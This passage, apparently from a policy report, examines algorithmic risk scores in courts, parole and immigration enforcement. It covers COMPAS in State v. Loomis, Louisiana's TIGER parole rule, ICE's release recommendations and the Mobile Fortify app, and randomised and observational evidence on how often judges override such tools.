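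An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that these warnings encourage scepticism without telling judges how much to discount the score. The warning on race, for example, mentions only that studies have "raised questions", although an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A judge who reads this warning could reasonably ignore the score, discount it slightly or change nothing.

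Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis, and a stronger warning would have been difficult to write because two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of people labelled "high" are arrested again, as are 20 per cent of those labelled "low". Each label then corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups, but people who are not arrested again may still be labelled "high" more often in one group than in the other. If 60 of 100 people in the first group are labelled "high", they include 24 of the 56 who are not arrested again, or 43 per cent. If 20 of 100 people in the second group are labelled "high", they include 8 of the 72 who are not arrested again, or 11 per cent. A warning that mentioned only one of these measures would mislead the judge.

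The Harvard comment also predicts that judges will anchor on the score, moving their own estimates towards it even when they know its weaknesses. That is plausible, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override such tools. The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods or restricting them until more studies exist.

When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) argued that there was no secret evidence, because he and the judge had received the same report. It added that he was free to question the assessment and that the sentence rested on other grounds. The Wisconsin judges had likewise noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 past arrests, and that he could have corrected any wrong answers.

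This reply addresses factual errors but not how the formula uses the facts. Suppose Daniel's lawyer shows that his missed hearing was a clerical error. She can subtract the points herself, lowering his scores to 3 and 4, and tell the judge that the recommendation under Dane County's rule should change from cash bail to a signature bond. If Loomis had proved that he had 10 past arrests and not 12, he could not have known whether the correction changed his score. Manchanda and colleagues note that nobody has shown secret formulas to be better, so courts would lose little by insisting on public ones.

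Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis* but would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe even though they had struggled to understand COMPAS. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. Trial judges, who have a full list of cases and only a page of warnings about the tool, are unlikely to understand it better than the justices did.

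### Later courts and the Ewert ruling

The federal government told the US Supreme Court that risk assessments raise "novel constitutional questions" but that Loomis's case was a poor one for answering them, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017). One reason it gave was that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the risk assessment. In June 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

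That same month, the Kansas Court of Appeals gave a defendant more protection in *State v. Walls*. The trial court had refused to show him the full details of his assessment under the LSI-R, an older and widely used risk tool. The appeal court held that this violated due process because he could not challenge the assessment's accuracy. The two rulings are compatible, since Loomis had seen the answers on which his score was based and Walls had not, but neither gives a defendant access to a secret formula.

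Canada's Supreme Court placed the burden of checking a risk tool on the authority that uses it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess prisoners. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that the service had broken this duty because it had known about the concern for years and had not done the research to resolve it. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased.

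In Wisconsin, too, nobody had checked whether COMPAS worked for the local population, but the court allowed judges to keep using it with a warning. The Canadian approach is better suited to the problem, because a prison service can commission a study that no judge could carry out during a sentencing hearing. However, the Canadian duty comes from a statute about prison information, so it does not directly protect a defendant whose score goes to a judge.

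## Scores and matches that settle detention, parole or removal

Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board may parole a prisoner only if a risk tool rates him low risk, so a worse rating rules out parole before the board hears him. Eric Loomis's judge, by contrast, was free to ignore the COMPAS score and order probation. Louisiana's legislators removed the board's choice openly, by statute. US immigration authorities came close to the same result by removing an option from a program and, according to one congressman, by letting officers trust a face match over a birth certificate.

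### How Louisiana tied parole to a score

The tool is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed it at Louisiana State University (LSU), using 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people who had left the state's prisons. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts its accuracy at 80 per cent or more, compared with 62 per cent for the 13-question form it replaced. TIGER's accuracy figure does not show how many of its errors overstate a person's risk, which is the kind of error that now keeps people in prison.

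None of this requires advanced AI. A researcher working on newer versions described using logistic regression, a decades-old method that was probably also used to build the PSA. ProPublica, which investigated TIGER with the news site Verite News in 2025, reports that the inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole revocations. Most of these facts cannot change, and none of the inputs reflects what the prisoner has done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

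Nordyke told ProPublica that he wanted prisons to use the scores to find the people most likely to reoffend and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018 the state also began using the scores in parole decisions, but board members could decide how much weight to give the scores. Some refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high rating. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses.

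The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) ended that discretion. Parole now requires a unanimous vote and five further conditions. The prisoner must have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, completed 100 hours of pre-release programming if his prison offers it, finished any drug treatment he needs, and taken a literacy, education or job-skills course. He must also have "obtained a low-risk level designation". That rating depends partly on facts he cannot change, such as his age at first arrest, though the wording makes it sound like something he can earn.

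The Louisiana Legislature's *2011 Louisiana Laws* (2011) already contained this condition in almost the same words. It cannot have applied to everyone, because the board was still paroling people with moderate ratings in 2021.

The board does not control who passes this test. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's policy *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) states that the board has "no authority" to determine when a prisoner becomes eligible. The state's corrections department determines that, and its head approves the risk tool. If the department replaced TIGER with a tool that used a different cutoff between low and moderate risk, some prisoners would gain or lose a hearing without a vote by the board or the legislature.

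About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. The rule will affect fewer people over time because, under the state legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), almost nobody who commits an offence on or after 1 August 2024 can get parole, whatever their score.

### Two prisoners with the same rating

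Calvin Alexander was due to go before the parole board in September 2024, but two months earlier prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible for parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had learned a trade, joined a drug treatment programme, attended anger management classes and kept a clean disciplinary record.

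Alexander received the rating partly because, decades earlier, he had broken the terms of his parole from a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. Parole violations count heavily in the score. Alexander cannot read or write, so he dictated his answers to ProPublica's questions to another prisoner. He said officials had told him that "there is nothing I can do to change it".

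Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, but he applied in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the board had revoked his parole twice before. The warden told the board how hard Allen had worked on his addictions, and that he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

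Some people in every risk group never reoffend, so Allen's success does not prove that his rating was wrong. The hearing allowed the board to look for evidence, such as the warden's account, that he was one of those people. Alexander had the same kind of evidence, but the board never heard it.

### Fewer paroles, but only partly because of the score

The number of prisoners paroled in Louisiana fell sharply after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. Figures for the two previous years come from ProPublica, and later figures come from the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

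| Period | Hearings | Paroled | Share paroled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 together | 1,785 | 858 | 48% |
| 2024 | 343 | 71 | 21% |
| 2025 | 391 | 114 | 29% |

Most of the fall in paroles came before the risk score rule took effect in August 2024. The board paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023, but only 71 people in all of 2024. Even if all 71 had been paroled before August, the average for those seven months would have been about ten a month. Landry's appointments are a more likely cause, since he chose five of the board's seven members. Two of his appointees have voted for parole in only about 21 per cent of their cases, roughly half the rate of the chair, whom his predecessor appointed.

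The board's executive director points to the kind of prisoner who is left. The share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43 per cent in 2012 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. That may well make cases harder, but such a gradual change cannot explain a collapse in a single year.

Cancelled hearings give a better idea of the score's effect. Officials cancelled at least 70 between 1 August and 13 December 2024 because of prisoners' ratings. If the board had heard those cases, it would have paroled about 15 people at its 2024 rate, or about 34 at its earlier rate. Neither figure includes prisoners who would have become eligible later but never got a hearing date because of their ratings.

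TIGER's rating can settle a case only by ruling out parole. A prisoner with a low rating still needs the votes of the board's members to be released. Ray Soileau got his hearing in August 2025, and both his mother, whom he had punched in the eye, and the assistant chief of the police force that arrested him asked the board to free him. Four of the five members agreed, but the vote had to be unanimous, so he stayed in prison. The old law would also have required a unanimous vote in his case, because he had fought the police during his arrest. He must now wait five years to apply again, instead of two under the old rule.

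### Louisiana's defence of the rule

The bill's author, Senator Patrick McMath, told a committee that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved parole. ProPublica objects that the board heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. This weakens his argument but does not refute it, because a board that hears fewer cases can still build up a backlog. A count of waiting applications would show whether there was one. But the law also requires the board to schedule hearings in the order in which people apply, where feasible, which fits poorly with the aim of hearing the most deserving first. The board could also have cleared weak applications quickly by having one member read each file.

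The state's own figures on public safety favour the old system. Among people released on parole, 22.2 per cent returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3 per cent of those who served their full sentences. The gap suggests that the board chose reasonably well when the score was one factor among several. It does not prove that parole reduces reoffending, because the board had picked the people it considered safest. A fairer test of the new rule would compare people whom the board paroled despite a moderate rating with parolees who had a low one.

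The rule also doesn't keep dangerous people in prison permanently. Many prisoners earn "good time", which shortens their sentence under a fixed formula, and the state must release them when the shortened sentence ends. The annual report describes a new programme for prisoners whose score bars them from parole but who are due for good-time release. The board reviews their risks and needs and considers what conditions of supervision to set. The score only lengthens these prisoners' stay, which gives the public some extra months or years of protection. Louisiana pays about $37,000 a year to keep someone in a state prison and about $2,200 to supervise a parolee.

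Consistency is the best argument for using a tool like TIGER. Rhett Covington, a senior corrections official and former parole officer, told LSU that before it arrived staff had "nothing but our experience and the biases that came along with that". The rule treats every moderate rating alike, whereas before 2024 a prisoner's chances depended on which members heard his case. But applying the same rule to every score can still treat people unequally. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, points out that people from poor neighbourhoods have had fewer chances to build the work history that counts in a prisoner's favour. She also notes that Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people but are more likely to have a conviction for it. The rule has no way to allow for either fact, as a board member could at a hearing.

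The state can also point out that the board still uses judgement. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), issued seven weeks after the rule took effect, promises "every eligible inmate meaningful consideration" and denies that its guidelines create a release formula. It lists the risk assessment last of eight factors. This description may be accurate for prisoners with a low risk rating, but no one else is eligible. Keith Jones, who served on the board until 2020, asked why the state should have a parole board at all if a score that prisoners cannot influence takes away its power.

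### Ways to challenge the rating

The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the parole rule may do that to people like Alexander, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence.

A similar argument failed in an earlier Louisiana case, *Howard v. Clark* (2013), in which a prisoner challenged changes to the rules on commutation, a reduction of a sentence by the governor. According to Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*, the federal appeals court for the region rejected his claim because a commutation would only have made him eligible for parole, so it was too speculative that the changes would lengthen his time in prison. Alexander's argument is stronger because the 2024 rule acts on parole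 directly and he already had a hearing date. He would still have to show a significant risk of a longer stay, and the case of Allen, who had the same rating and a similar history, would be useful evidence.

Louisiana law gives prisoners no right to appeal a parole board's decision unless the board revoked their parole without a hearing. The legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025, but the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* still contains the low-risk condition. However, another part of the same section, written when the state was first adopting such a tool, describes it as something for the board's "consideration and use".

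A prisoner whom a formula has excluded from parole can still apply for commutation, and the board expects more applications as parole becomes harder to get. An applicant needs four votes from the Board of Pardons, whose five members also sit on the parole board, and then approval from the governor, who campaigned against early release.

### Virginia's requirement of a human decision

Virginia took the opposite position a year later. Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced House Bill 1642 to prevent "over-reliance" on AI tools and keep human judgement central to decisions about people's liberty, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The bill became law in April 2025. The Code of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2025) reserves all decisions on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole to the judge or other person in charge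 of them, and forbids making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The law covers plain formulas, because it applies to "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and produces recommendations or predictions. TIGER would clearly fall under it, whereas the EU's AI Act might not cover a points table that officials drew up by hand.

It is less certain that the Virginia law would stop a rule like Louisiana's. A parole board would find it hard to defend refusing Alexander only because of a program's rating, but Louisiana's board never refused him. The legislature set a condition and the corrections department applied it, so nobody made a parole decision in the usual sense. A state could argue that a low rating is a condition of eligibility, like serving a minimum part of the sentence. But a minimum term is the same for everyone with the same sentence,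 while a risk rating is a prediction about one person. The argument against the state seems stronger, because the Virginia law covers decisions "related to" parole, and shutting someone out of a hearing is surely related to it. Even so, a later legislature could pass a Louisiana-style rule as an exception.

An earlier version of the Virginia General Assembly's bill would have handled the case better, because it provided that a tool's prediction "shall not be the sole basis" for any decision about detention, prosecution or parole. As far as anyone has reported, Alexander had met the other requirements, so his rating seems to have been the only reason he lost his hearing.

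The enacted text requires only "involvement" and, unlike the British statute on automated decisions, does not say that the involvement must be meaningful. A judge who detained everyone with a high score, without looking at anything else, would still be involved in every case. The law also makes the use of a prediction subject to any objection "permitted by law", which preserves existing rights without creating new ones. That paragraph of the law does not require anyone to tell a defendant that a score exists.

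### How ICE removed the option to release

In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) narrowed its officers' choices without any new statute by changing the Risk Classification Assessment, a program it had used across the country since 2013. An officer booking someone into custody entered facts such as criminal record and family ties. The program rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended what to do. ICE removed release from the possible recommendations, in line with President Trump's orders on immigration enforcement, and stressed that its staff still had the final say.

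The class action *Velesaca v. Decker*, which concerned ICE's New York field office, tested that defence. The plaintiffs relied on ICE's own data about people the program had rated low risk. The office released about 47 per cent of them from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019.

In 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the office had a policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required it to assess each person individually. That finding undercuts ICE's defence. Officers kept the power to release people, but they used it for only 3 per cent of low-risk people, so it gave the rest little protection.

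We cannot tell from the figures how much of the change came from the software. Officers had also received new orders, and many might have detained the same people even if the program had still recommended release. But the edit made releasing someone harder and riskier for officers. Before it, an officer could release a low-risk person on the program's advice. Afterwards, she had to do so without that advice and would have to explain herself if the person disappeared.

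ICE got this result without changing the risk ratings. The program still rated people as low risk, but the agency stopped letting that rating lead to a recommendation of release. An auditor who checked only the ratings' accuracy would have missed the change. Finding it would have required comparing the lists of possible recommendations from before and after.

The New York detainees had one legal advantage over Alexander because Congress had given immigration officers discretion over release, and a court could require the office to use it. Louisiana's legislature took that discretion away from its parole board, so the board breaks no duty by refusing to hear him.

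### A face match as proof of status

Mobile Fortify is an app that lets immigration officers photograph someone's face with a phone and search government records for a match. If it finds one, it returns a name and information about the person's immigration status. In October 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had stated that they treat an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a foreigner.

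Such an instruction would let a search result decide the matter. The officer would still make the arrest, but nothing the person said or showed her could change the outcome. Thompson's account is second-hand, and the written guidance to officers would be better evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as a lawful way to verify identity and immigration status, and says it sets a high threshold for declaring a match.

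A high threshold reduces false matches, but it does not address Thompson's concern about what officers do when a match and a document disagree. Some false matches will occur at any practical threshold. In an Oregon court case, an official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. Reporting on the case found that both names were wrong.

Even a correct match is not "definitive" evidence of immigration status, because it links a face to a record that can be out of date. Someone who entered on a visa and later became a citizen may still match the old photograph. Her passport would then be the more reliable evidence of her status, but an officer following the reported rule could disregard it.

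Illinois and Chicago challenged Mobile Fortify in a federal lawsuit in January 2026, as part of a wider case against immigration agents' tactics. A lawsuit can take months, but an officer can detain someone within minutes of a match. The simplest protection would be to instruct officers to treat a match as a reason to ask questions and to check documents showing citizenship before making an arrest.

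## Do human decision-makers depart from the machine?

Louisiana's parole board cannot parole a prisoner whom TIGER rates a moderate risk, but most officials who receive a score or recommendation may reject it. American bail judges often do, and the typical judge in Kentucky has rejected more recommended releases than she has accepted. In Spain, police and prison staff reportedly keep the software's rating in at least 95 per cent of cases. None of these figures alone shows whether officials are deferring to the tool or using their discretion well.

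### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions, run in Dane County, Wisconsin, and described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for everyone facing a first bail decision. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only one clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

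The early results cover 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the printout followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) put the figure at about 76 per cent. In the same counts, judges who never saw the recommendation made the same decision as the tool in 70 per cent of cases, so the judges' agreement with the tool does not show that they were following it.

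| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The printout therefore raised agreement by about six cases in 100. Most of the remaining agreement would have happened anyway, since judges consider many of the same facts that the tool uses. Manchanda and colleagues found that age and earlier warrants were among the facts that best predicted magistrates' decisions in Harris County, and both resemble inputs to the PSA.

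Judges who had the printout rejected about half of its recommendations for cash bail but only 11 per cent of those for a signature bond, so most of their overrides were lenient. This is surprising because a judge is more likely to face criticism for releasing someone than for detaining them.

The tool may matter most when the judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The court official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which supported the signature bond.

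### Counting errors that nobody can see

It is harder to find out whether the printout led to better decisions. Researchers count a signature bond as an error if the defendant then misses court or faces a new arrest. They count cash bail as an error if the defendant would have done neither on a signature bond, but they cannot observe what he would have done. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this "selective labels problem" arises because the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

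Randomisation lets the researchers measure the change in errors without knowing how many errors there were. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers do not know this number, but it should be about the same in both groups. If judges without the printout give signature bonds to 58 of these 75 people, and judges with it give them to 61, unnecessary cash bail has fallen by three cases in 100. The difference would still be three if the true number were 80.

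Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also estimated that if the court had followed the tool's recommendation in every case, there would have been more unnecessary cash bail, partly because the county's rule recommended it in 36 per cent of cases while judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, although that test dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models.

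*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial, with two years of follow-up. The tool's influence was clearer at particular scores. Among defendants with an arrest score of 5, like Daniel, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the printout group faced a new arrest, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, which was not a significant difference. Missed hearings, days in jail before trial and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

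### What the null result means

Judges' decisions did move towards the tool's recommendations, so the result does not show that they ignored it. Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for why outcomes stayed the same. The scores may have been bad at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with very different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could not have helped much.

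Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool caused no harm. That seems too generous, because the court asked for money from 13 more of every 100 people with Daniel's score and got no measurable benefit.

A null result also does not rule out effects that the trial was too small to detect. In the early data, 49 people in the group without the printout faced a new violent arrest, compared with 60 in the group with it. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11. If a tool prevented one violent arrest in ten, only about five fewer people would have been arrested, a difference too small for the trial to detect. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

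The study may also have understated the tool's influence, because the same judges decided cases with and without the printout. A judge who saw the recommendation in every second case might have started applying its logic in the others. A result from one county is also weak evidence about places with a more accurate tool or where officials face more pressure to comply.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

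In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a network of progressive lawyers. The rate rose by only four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, found that this small effect faded as judges went back to their earlier practice.

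But *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) shows that the recommendation did influence judges. Kentucky judges already knew whether the tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk, and the reform added a recommendation without changing these ratings. Albright used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because judges received no recommendation for them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that just before the reform, judges released only 32 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, the share rose by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

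This rise is larger than the increase in releases partly because it includes defendants who would have left jail either way. For them, release without money bail means not having to pay, for example, $500 to go home.

Daniel's case shows how small facts can change a recommendation. Under Kentucky's points table he would have 11 points, seven of them for his pending charge, if he had a settled local address, an income and no history of drug or alcohol abuse. He would count as a moderate risk, and the judge would receive a recommendation not to ask for money. Without the address and the income he would have 14 points, the lowest high-risk score, and the judge would receive no recommendation.

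Albright found that lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent among defendants just below this cut-off. The judges had no new information that could explain the change. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges' reputations, because they could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Judges may also simply have taken the legislature's wishes seriously. In either case, advice can change decisions without any new prediction. That makes it more likely that releases in New York collapsed partly because ICE stopped its program from recommending release.

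Black defendants gained less from the reform than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported an earlier finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a racial gap if judges can choose when to follow it. Requiring judges to follow it would close this particular gap, but would also prevent them from correcting a wrong score.

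### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s because the state wanted to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores therefore influenced sentencing, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

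Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, so overall incarceration for non-violent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if officials gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

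Many of the overrides benefited young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

A judge who spares a 20-year-old prison because she thinks he is less to blame may have judged his risk correctly. Sentencing law lets her pursue aims that the tool does not measure. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count her decision as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors for this reason.

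Other overrides are harder to defend. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities. But in the courts that seemed to respond to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for others, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores.

### Which judges improve on the tool

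Bail is a fairer test of whether overrides are correct, because the law often gives the judge a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. Judges there overrode 18 per cent of the tool's recommendations between 2016 and 2020. As in Dane County, they rejected harsh advice much more often than lenient advice, overriding over half of the recommendations to detain but only 12 per cent of those to release.

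A judge who releases more people will usually see more missed hearings, even if she chooses well. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened had the court released the 80 with the lowest scores. Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so how they would have behaved on release was unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar people whom other judges had released.

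Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random choices. On average, the judges' use of discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent did better than the tool. They were similar to the weaker judges in age, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, none of which the tool considered. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

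These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where obeying the tool would have produced more errors than the judges made, because the two studies asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the tool ranks defendants. The Dane County comparison also included the local rule for which scores lead to cash bail. A tool can rank people better than most judges and still give bad advice if officials set the threshold too low.

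### The same override rate, good and bad

The stronger and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by counting overrides. To see why, suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, and four officials each review all 100.

| Official | Overrides | Tool's errors corrected | Sound advice rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
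|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks well | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Picks at random | 10 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Distrusts the tool | 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The second and third officials have the same override rate, but one makes nine times as many wrong decisions as the other. The official who accepts everything does better than the one who picks at random, although only the latter seems to exercise independent judgement. The fourth official has the worst result despite finding every error.

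A high override rate can also be appropriate. If the tool were wrong 40 times in 100, an official who overrode exactly those 40 recommendations would make no mistakes. An override rate is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, and someone has to check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. In sentencing, people must first agree on what counts as a wrong decision.

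### Laboratory experiments

In experiments, researchers know the right answer and can control what participants see, but the participants are mostly members of the public, not judges. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. In a 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw the tool's predictions did better than those who did not, but they often departed from those predictions and did significantly worse than the tool alone. The advice also affected predictions differently for Black and white defendants at high risk.

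*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants assessed legal cases either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, those who had judged first stayed closer to what the testimony indicated. When it was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in the initial experiment, but the benefit was not statistically significant in the larger one. These results support having officials record a view before opening the recommendation. This would take extra time, and officials who know the recommendation is coming might record their first view carelessly.

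The finding may also apply to generative AI, but researchers would need a different measure, because a caseworker cannot override a fact that a summary leaves out. They could leave facts out of summaries on purpose and count how many of the omissions caseworkers find.

### Police, prison staff and immigration caseworkers

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The rating helps determine how much protection she receives. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in about 95 per cent of cases. Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk of violence and reoffending, and its ratings inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff reportedly change only about 3 per cent of them.

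These rates of agreement are much higher than those in the American courts, which suggests that the ratings often determine the outcome. But nobody knows how officers would have rated the same cases without the software, and that kind of comparison is what made the Dane County figures useful. Some disagreement may also go unrecorded. If officers answer the questions that feed the tool, one who thinks a woman is in danger can raise her rating without an override by choosing the more serious answer where two seem possible.

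Staff who reject a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool reportedly have to write down a reason, while those who accept it do not. A supervisor can review a written reason, but requiring one only for rejections makes accepting quicker. If each explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who rejects the recommendation in 12 of her 60 files a day would spend an hour writing reasons. Even without targets, a rule like this can push staff towards acceptance. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove the imbalance, though caseworkers might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

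### Does human oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green drew a broader conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs the decision, and if something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a tool that somebody else chose.

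Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried. They conclude that the evidence does not show judges relying too much on risk tools or using them as mental shortcuts. They think the frequent overrides and the declining influence of Virginia's scores should calm fears of automation bias. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have good evidence that American judges do not simply obey the tools. Green's objection is about whether people correct a tool's mistakes, and frequent overrides do not show that they do. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied rejected plenty of advice and made the results worse by doing so. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the printout made judges better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The evidence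 on this point favours Green, with the important exception of the one judge in ten who improved on the tool.

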